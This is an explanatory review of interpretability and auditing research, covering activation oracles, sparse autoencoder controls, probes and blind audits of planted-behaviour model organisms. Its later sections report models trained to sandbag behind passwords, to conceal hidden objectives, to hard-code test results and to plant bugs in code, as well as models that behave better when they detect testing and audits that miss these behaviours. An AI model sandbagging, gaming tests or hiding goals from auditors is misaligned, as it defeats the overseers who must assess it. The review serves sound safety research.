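An activation oracle answers questions about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a placeholder for each recorded activation. At each placeholder, software adds the recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, scaled to the same length:

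$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle is trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions another model was following, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after those whose activations were recorded. Researchers can generate these prediction examples from any text.

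Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

Researchers can also get a numerical score from an oracle. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, and compares the oracle's scores for the two words. It repeats the question with the words reversed, because the oracle may be biased towards whichever comes last. Newer oracles can also receive activations from more of the model, and the one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives them from every layer.

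Relying on an activation oracle assumes that training it on questions with known answers will also make it right when nobody knows the answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between information being present in an activation and the oracle being able to put it into words. An oracle may fail to report information that is present, so its "no" is weak evidence that the information is missing.

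Natural language autoencoders don't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both train to reduce the same error:

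$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-AR(z)\rVert_2^2$$

Here *AR(z)* is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions, and training favours the ones that lead to better reconstructions. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

That figure measures how close two lists of numbers are. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that it doesn't measure whether the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong, for example by naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. They trust a claim more when it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

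The researchers also tested a description by editing it and checking whether the model's output changed. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

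In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) checked whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal anything that the text doesn't. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B questions about a text's author or date, such as the writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate with the text alone, so the descriptions may add less for such models.

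Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training can make the tool less useful. Scores on every test improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept getting better, but the descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. This may be because a verbalizer can help the reconstructor by repeating the original text, which gives an auditor no new information. A short final phase of training that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate, but applying the same reward throughout training made them vague.

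### Shared software and dictionaries

Researchers rarely build all of this from scratch. TransformerLens and nnsight are free software libraries that record and change the activations of open models, which is most of what probing and patching require. circuit-tracer computes attribution graphs from existing transcoders, displays them in a browser, and lets users set a feature to any value and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up features and the passages that activate them without writing code. It also runs natural language autoencoders and accepts new ones from outside researchers.

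The largest shared collection of dictionaries is probably Gemma Scope 2, which Google released for its open Gemma 3 models. McDougall and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million entries. Cross-layer transcoders are available only for the two smallest models. The licence lets anyone reuse the files if they give credit, so researchers without the computing power to train a dictionary can still study one.

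Sharing also lets researchers check each other's work on the same material. According to Neuronpedia, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations worked together to replicate and extend the attribution-graph results. Gemma Scope 2 includes some dictionaries that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. Anyone can check whether these dictionaries contain the same entries, much as Regnault compared thermometers of the same type. An entry that appears in only one dictionary may be a product of the training run rather than a concept the model uses.

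The Google DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope 2 has made fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders a lower priority, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

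## Checking interpretability tools against controls and simpler methods

Doubts about sparse autoencoders had been growing since early 2025. Several teams found that the features a sparse autoencoder learns can look convincing even when there is nothing to find, and that simpler methods often do the same job better. Both findings came from comparisons that researchers can run on most interpretability tools.

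### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights makes a good negative control. Nobody has trained it, so a tool for finding learned concepts shouldn't find any.

A well-known early example is a test of saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the last layer back to the first, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on images with random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. Many methods produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that could only guess at digits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method that multiplies its map by the image itself. The outline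 of a bird stayed visible no matter how much of the network was randomized, presumably because the outline came from the image.

Passing the sanity check for saliency maps proves little about a saliency method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Two methods that work differently both passed, so the check gave no reason to prefer either.

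A probe that labels words by part of speech may be picking up something the model represents, or it may have memorised each word's label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a negative control by assigning each word a fixed random label and training a probe on those labels. A probe can score well on this task only by memorising. If a probe gets 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, the 97% is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

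Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights control to sparse autoencoders trained on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They compared trained models from Pythia, a family of open models, with their untrained versions and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on the activations of every version and had a language model explain 100 entries from each autoencoder's dictionary. To score an explanation, they marked words in some passages and asked a language model which marks fitted the explanation.

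In many settings, especially with larger models, the explanations scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so lenient scoring alone does not explain the result.

The likely explanation is that text already has the structure a dictionary looks for. Suppose the input for a token is a sum of a few directions from a large set, so *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and most of the numbers in *z* are zero. A random layer that multiplies the input by a matrix *W* gives

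$$Wx=W(Dz)=(WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of *z* are still active. A dictionary trained on the output can therefore have an entry for a particular word, and an explanation such as "the word 'deadline'" will score very well. Heap and colleagues explored this only in toy models and did not determine the cause.

They also found that the range of tokens a dictionary entry responds to does separate trained networks from random ones. Entries in random networks tend to respond to one token or a handful, while entries in the later layers of trained networks respond to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. So dictionaries may well find learned concepts in trained models, but a high average score for the explanations doesn't show that they have.

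### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. In one version they fixed the decoder, which holds the dictionary's directions, at random values. In another they did the same to the encoder, which determines when each entry is active. In a third they trained the decoder's directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. They compared these versions with fully trained dictionaries, partly using tests from SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

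The partly random dictionaries did about as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 for the quality of their explanations, against 0.90 for the trained dictionaries. When a single entry had to detect a concept, such as the topic of a news story, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. In an editing test, researchers change one fact about a subject, for example so that the model puts Paris in Japan, and check that other facts stay the same. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 on this test and the trained ones 0.72.

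The dictionaries were less random than these figures suggest. The near-matches on explanations and editing came from the version whose directions could move. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 as long as the whole. Two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so an entry can point towards a real concept nearly thirty times more strongly than a random direction would. With a completely fixed decoder, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in a similar dictionary the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The concept test is harder to defend, because one dictionary with a fixed decoder matched its trained counterpart at 0.70, and with more than 70,000 entries to choose from, some will track a concept by luck.

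As a positive control, Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

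How often each direction appeared helps explain the high variance figure. At the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity. A dictionary can therefore rebuild most of an activation from these common directions while missing nearly all the rare ones.

### Readings that could not show absence

A tool that misses something real is as misleading as one that detects something that isn't there, because people may take a negative result as evidence of absence. Reblitz-Richardson documents six measurement failures from his own research on how models decide to refuse requests, including a clear example of this problem.

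One researcher tested whether the direction that represents refusal in a model lies within the three-dimensional subspace spanned by the directions that represent moral content. He measured how much of the refusal direction's length falls inside that subspace, where a value near 1 means that the direction lies almost entirely within it. He took the measurement at the end of the prompt, where the model decides whether to refuse.

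Even a random direction falls partly inside the subspace by chance. If activations use *n* dimensions equally, the typical share of its length inside a subspace of *k* dimensions is about √(*k*/*n*). With three dimensions out of 4,000, that is 0.03, so a direction that scored 0.4 would stand out. Real activations don't use all their dimensions equally, so Reblitz-Richardson calculated an effective number, the participation ratio, from the variances *λ* along the activations' main directions:

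$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio is 10 for ten equal variances, but only 1.2 when one variance is 91 and the other nine are 1. In the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the ratio was 14.7 at the end of the prompt and 40 or more at the words of the request. The typical chance value at the end of the prompt is therefore about √(3/14.7), or 0.45.

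As a positive control, one researcher left known moral directions out of the moral subspace one at a time and measured how far each fell inside it. They scored between 0.40 and 0.47. For the null, which shows what chance alone produces, he drew random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations, and 95% of them scored below 0.557. The score therefore did not distinguish known moral directions from random ones. A score of 0.42 for the refusal direction would not have shown that refusal is unrelated to morality, because known moral directions scored in the same range.

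More data wouldn't fix this, because the space at that token is too narrow for the measurement. Reblitz-Richardson recommends measuring at another token or comparing two directions directly. He also warns against relying on the participation ratio alone. One of his four models had a low ratio, but its positive control still scored higher than the null (0.53 vs. 0.48).

### An attribution that added up to three

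Another failure concerns attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step. To find which heads push a model towards refusal, researchers calculate how much each head, each MLP and the original input add to the residual stream along the refusal direction. The ratio between the sum of these contributions and the actual total should be 1, but Reblitz-Richardson got 3.05 in OLMo-3.

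The calculation had left out the step in which OLMo-3 rescales the output of each attention step and each MLP before adding it to the stream. Models such as Llama add the output unchanged. If two heads produce 6 and 3 and the model then divides by three, their contributions are 2 and 1. The fix works because, at any one token, the rescaling multiplies every contribution to a given output by the same factors. With the correct factors, the ratio came to 0.9999. The mistake had also distorted the relative importance of the parts, because different layers rescale by different amounts. Correcting it raised the MLPs' share from 0.23 to 0.384.

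His software had a check for this, but it only required the ratio to be at least 0.90, so 3.05 passed. He now requires the ratio to be between 0.90 and 1.10.

### The remaining failures and four rules

In Qwen2.5-7B, a few unusually large activation values pushed the 95th percentile for random directions up to 0.92, leaving almost no room for a real effect to stand out. Llama-3.1-8B also has an unusually large value, and Reblitz-Richardson feared it had spoiled his readings at the end of the prompt. It caused problems only at other tokens, so discarding those readings would have thrown out good data.

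He also tested whether inserting text into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, could change whether it refused a request. Text that made a request sound harmful caused the model to refuse harmless requests, but text that made a request sound innocent reversed none of seven refusals. Those seven failures were weak evidence that the model's reasoning could only push it towards refusing, because they are compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 43%, and he had chosen requests that the model was already sure to refuse. Stronger text reversed six out of ten refusals.

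The last failure came from comparing models at the wrong layer. Scores were positive if a model was easier to push towards refusal than away from it. At layer 16, Llama scored +0.82 and OLMo scored −0.20, but Llama's decision was already fixed by that layer. At layer 12, Llama scored −0.28 and OLMo scored −0.54, so most of the difference disappeared.

Reblitz-Richardson draws four rules from all this:

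- Calibrate the instrument with positive controls, and compare them with the null before interpreting any other reading.
- When an intervention gives erratic results, check whether it has a steady effect on another outcome that it should also change. One of his patches changed Llama's refusals erratically but its moral judgments consistently, so the patch worked and the refusals were simply at their ceiling.
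- Before paying for more computation, work out whether any affordable number of examples could settle the question.
- Say at which layer a measurement was made, relative to where the model makes its decision.

The rules are sensible, but the evidence comes from one research programme on four models, with each failure shown in only one or two of them. Nobody outside the programme has replicated the work, and the work can't show how many failures the rules miss. One of the programme's published findings was that late layers are 7 to 15 times more fragile than early ones, but the difference shrank to about twofold after a correction for activation size. The error was found through a fresh reading of the published results, not by applying the rules.

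Another of his results failed a negative control. Pushing Llama's activations along a "harm" direction had seemed to reverse 23% of its replies. When he repeated the test alongside random directions of the same length, the harm direction reversed no replies, while some random directions reversed 60% or more.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

A tool can pass all its controls and still not be worth using if a simpler method gives better answers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this with probes on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. Their dictionary probes used the 16 or 128 entries whose activity differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

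One study tested whether adding dictionary probes to the standard methods improves results. For each dataset, it picked the method that did best on one set of examples and scored that method on another, first with dictionary probes among the options and then without. Using separate examples kept lucky results on the final test from determining the choice. With plenty of data, the dictionary probe was picked for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including it slightly lowered the average score. Including it also didn't help when data were scarce or one answer was rare. In direct comparisons, logistic regression did better than dictionary probes with wrong training labels or with test examples unlike the training ones.

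One entry shows how such a probe can fail. It recognised the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the chance that a method scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the entry mostly tracked the English phrase rather than the concept it had seemed to represent.

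They also showed that a weak baseline can make a dictionary look more useful than it is. Dictionary probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. On a smaller set of datasets, dictionary probes that used every token beat last-token baselines on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it brings the concept into its reply. The tests covered 500 concepts in two Gemma models. For steering, a language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 separately for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall.

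| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary entry, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary entry, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The dictionaries scored poorly at detection largely because of how their entries were labelled. The AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues chose each entry by how well it separated labelled examples rather than by its automatic explanation. That only matches a method that counts words without using the model's activations, so this task is a poor test of what any tool reveals about a model's internals. The linear probe was excellent at detection but nearly useless for steering, which fits the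 earlier point that a probe can find information without finding what the model uses.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They labelled dictionary entries by matching their activity to the tags people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Entries labelled this way steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' tests, but less well than prompting.

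Better labels clearly help, but the comparison with LoRA favors the dictionaries. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matching entries for each site, so they tested concepts that the dictionary was known to cover. They took the LoRA score from the earlier tests on other concepts. The new concepts may have been easier, since prompting also did better on them.

Google DeepMind researchers published negative results in 2025. Korznikov and colleagues cite these results and *AxBench* as evidence that dictionaries perform less well than hoped in practical use.

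### Finding what nobody was looking for

The main argument in defence of dictionaries is that these comparisons test the wrong thing, because a dictionary, unlike a probe, can find concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest that the two approaches could complement each other.

Some of the best evidence for the argument comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who are sceptical of it. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, they found a dictionary entry that responded to ungrammatical text. It often disagreed with the labels, and was usually right when it did. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they disagreed with 25% of the labels. In another dataset, of human and AI writing, the entry that best separated the two responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a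 full stop and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about writing style.

Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that logistic regression could reveal both problems, and concluded that the dictionary had no special advantage. They are right that a baseline can do this, but they ran those checks after they had learned from the dictionary what to look for. Someone who routinely read through a baseline's apparent mistakes might still have noticed the bad labels without the dictionary. Two examples are too few to establish which approach finds more problems.

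Dictionaries may also fail to give a full list of what a model represents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, dictionaries with about 131,000 entries had only 30% in common. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one useful way to break down activations, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. TopK dictionaries varied more from run to run than an older type, even though they did best at recovering the known directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Most dictionaries missed rare directions in that data, which is a particular worry because an unusual and dangerous behaviour might well depend on a rare direction.

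Even when the right entry exists, searching the labels may not find it. Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

A dictionary is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, as long as someone checks each one by changing the activations or collecting new examples. An investigator who finds no entry for deception has learned very little about whether the model deceives. It is still unclear whether dictionaries produce better hypotheses than simpler methods, because the comparisons above scored concepts chosen in advance. A fairer test would count what investigators discover with and without a dictionary, in models with hidden properties that someone else already knows.

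## Testing tools on models with planted properties

Researchers can run that fairer test on any interpretability tool or on a whole investigation. One team builds a model with a known mechanism or a hidden behaviour, and a second team investigates it without being told what was planted. The share of planted properties that the second team finds estimates its true positive rate, and its results on models with nothing planted give its false positive rate. Planted properties, like the physicists' injected pulses, may not resemble the real ones.

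### Networks with a known mechanism

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. One program calculates, at each point in a text, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". Given "xacx", it marks each "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1, and then averages the marks so far, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP does the marking and an attention layer does the averaging, so a tool that attributes the calculation to any other part is wrong.

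Compiled networks look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own dimensions, so a tool might do well on them and badly on trained ones. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to follow a known program, using a version of activation patching. During training, they replaced the value of one variable in the program with its value from another input. They made the same swap in the part of the network assigned to that variable, and penalised the network if its output differed from the program's. They also swapped activations in the unassigned parts and penalised any change in the output, because otherwise the network could do part of the computation there.

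The collection has 86 networks. Gupta and colleagues used the main 16 to compare five methods that search for the parts of a network responsible for a task, and they clearly ranked two methods whose order had been uncertain in earlier tests. But these networks are small and each performs a single task, so a tool that can find how one of them counts letters might still fail to detect lying in a language model.

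### Blind audits

For larger models, researchers usually plant a behaviour through extra training and don't know exactly which parts of the model produce it. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. In an auditing game, investigators have to work out what the behaviour is, or whether there is one.

In 2025, Anthropic ran such a game with a model it had trained to pursue an objective and then to conceal it. The objective was a kind of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways the developers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Four attempts on one model show that teams can find such an objective, but they aren't enough to estimate a reliable success rate. The game also didn't test whether teams would report a hidden objective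 in a model that had none.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners tested this, and the investigators did badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers that performed worse unless the prompt contained a "password". To prove that it had the ability, each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with the password than without it. The other three models were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion.

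A blue team of similar size received the models' weights and test results. For the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes for deception. For the second it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It then had to say how likely each model was to be a sandbagger:

| Model | What it was | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
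| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign, switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five benign would have scored three. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Yew was a copy of a small model that the team already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. (Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities.)

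Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to match the output probabilities of a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The probes detected deception in one sandbagger, but they also gave false alarms on the double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training worked best, and a single correct example from a test was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance on it. Training sometimes raised benign models' scores too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof. The blue team ran out of time to try training on Oak's hacking exercises or on Yew, and later analysis suggests that it would probably have corrected both verdicts. The time limit therefore partly explains the poor result. Five models and one team are also too few to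 give a meaningful error rate for any of the methods.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human players with an agent, which can start fresh every time. They planted 14 behaviours in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One version flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

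The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. They also taught the model not to confess in two ways. The milder method trained it on conversations with the confessions removed, and the harsher one also penalised the original confessions. Using every combination of methods for each behaviour produced 56 models.

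The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It chats with the target, uses whatever extra tool it has, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language model decides whether any of them is right. Each tool gets 16 runs on every target.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the openings | 58.0% |
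| Writing the user's side of the chat, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a program that tests models in long conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that use the model's activations performed worse than the best tools that use only text. On models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the harsher concealment training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

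Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, but they did help in one case, where the target criticised proposed AI regulations. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without a tool, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two text-only tools. This is weak support for the idea that sparse autoencoders are especially good at finding behaviours nobody was looking for.

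Allowing ten guesses makes the test fairly lenient. The success rates also don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) has a better design in this respect, pairing each of its five misaligned models with a control trained on the same user prompts but with harmless answers.

### Why a good tool may not help

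While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues used a simpler test that checked only whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but hardly helped the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

In two thirds of the runs where the investigator had a tool for making the target continue raw text, it never used it. The version with a helper model did much better because the helper tried many openings automatically.

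A tool can also distract investigators. Those with Petri's transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as those without them, and half of those with transcripts used their questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty made some confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

Finally, the investigator may see the evidence but fail to interpret it. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked up features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

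Because of this gap, a tool's score in isolation is a poor guide to its value in an audit. The gap may partly reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5 as an investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that it may narrow as investigators become more capable. A tool that fails with Haiku 4.5 could still be useful to an expert, but somebody would have to test that with experts.

### What a clean assessment is worth

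Before they release a model, developers look for dangerous tendencies and report what they find. Alexa Pan argued in July 2026 that a clean result from such an assessment counts only as far as its true positive rate is known. Bayes' rule shows why. If *π* is the probability that the model has a dangerous tendency before the assessment, then the probability after a clean result is

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{\pi(1-\text{TPR})}{\pi(1-\text{TPR})+(1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})}$$

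Suppose the initial probability is 10% and the assessment never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability to about 1.1% if the true positive rate is 0.9, but only to about 7.2% if the rate is 0.3. Someone who doesn't know the true positive rate can't tell whether a clean result rules out most of the risk or only about a quarter of it.

The false positive rate matters much less for a clean result. If it were 10% instead of zero, the 1.1% would become 1.2%. It matters more when the assessment flags a model, which at the same rates would have only a 50% chance of being dangerous.

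Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, states "moderate confidence" that the model has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. The report doesn't express this confidence as a true positive rate for its audit, but it does describe tests of the audit on model organisms.

In the most recent test, Anthropic's audit missed a model's planted behaviour, which was to put bugs into code only after working through several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic says that its audits succeeded in all the earlier exercises. In one of these, an automated auditor working alone identified 7 out of 10 models with odd behaviours. With only ten models, the 95% interval for the auditor's success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. If a model had a 10% risk of such a behaviour before the audit, a clean result could therefore leave a risk anywhere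 from under 1% to nearly 7%.

Anthropic reasonably replies that the audit is only one of its sources of evidence. It also monitors how the model behaves in real work inside the company, and this monitoring detected the behaviour that the audit missed. It adds that nobody at Anthropic currently uses models in a way that would trigger those bugs. Other evidence can make up for a weak audit, as long as it catches what the audit misses. Current use also stops being reassuring once somebody introduces a new tool with a shared memory file.

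A single rate would hide differences between kinds of model. Anthropic distinguishes models that pursue bad goals almost everywhere from models that misbehave only in rare situations, and expects an audit to catch the first kind more easily. Publishing a separate rate for each kind, along with the number of models it is based on, would be more informative.

### Whether planted properties resemble real ones

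All such rates were measured on behaviours that researchers planted. Behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find, and there is evidence for both.

Planted behaviours may be too easy to detect because narrow training leaves traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work showing that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a natural tendency might be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging tied to a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model works out for itself. Researchers can also plant only behaviours they have thought of.

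But planted behaviours may also be harder to find than ones that arise naturally. A model trained directly to sandbag doesn't need to reason about it, so reading its written reasoning won't help, whereas a model that decided to sandbag might write its plan down. Anthropic's bug-writing model was also an unusually demanding case, because Anthropic chose a behaviour that would be hard to detect in an audit.

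The training method can affect how easily a planted behaviour is found as much as the behaviour itself does. Averaged over all tools, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 planted behaviours. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some model organisms are hard to read because training has damaged them. They re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which plants the same harmless quirks with different training methods. Two of these models showed their quirk equally often, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself.

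Across the 19 models, the logit lens revealed the quirk better in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A tool might therefore fail on a damaged model and work on a healthy one. Training on documents caused the opposite problem by leaving obvious signs of the quirk in the activations. These are correlations in small models, and Wang and colleagues report the clearest link for the logit lens, so the results don't establish how strongly damage affects other tools.

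Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model organism still chats, reasons and answers factual questions like the original. They also suggest blending its weights with the original model's:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

The planted behaviour is at full strength when *q* = 1 and absent when *q* = 0. A value in between can keep much of the behaviour while repairing some of the damage.

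Another answer is to let the behaviour arise more naturally. Anthropic trained four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 using realistic variants of its normal training process. Its automated audit rated all four as less aligned than comparison models, and a short manual review found serious deception in each. The review also found milder problems in all four comparison models, problems that Anthropic attributes to how it had trained them. This is probably the most relevant evidence that audits can find naturally occurring problems, but it covers only one route to misalignment.

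Researchers cannot use a single correction factor to convert success rates on planted behaviours into success rates on real ones, because planted behaviours may overstate the performance of some tools and understate that of others. It is safer to test each tool on models trained with several methods and give the most weight to the worst result. Failure on most of these models shows a clear problem with the tool, but success on all of them does not rule out failure in cases that researchers did not know how to test.

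### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in real use. This can make ordinary tests less reliable. It can also make estimates of how well an audit works less reliable, because most model organisms misbehave whether or not they recognise the test.

Suppose an audit catches 90% of dangerous models that ignore signs of testing, but only 10% of those that behave well when they notice such signs. If dangerous models were split evenly between the two kinds, the audit would catch 50% of them. Assuming no false alarms, a clean result would then lower the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 5.3%. Researchers who had tested the audit only on models that ignore the signs would calculate 1.1%.

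One way to look for evaluation awareness is to read what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. It is less informative when a model doesn't mention being tested. Heidari and colleagues gave 1,000 prompts from MASK, the lying test, to six open models. A language model used as a judge found no awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's replies.

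Heidari and colleagues built a probe on the models' activations from 16 pairs of prompts, which told the model that it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated MASK prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7. But its score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted it better.

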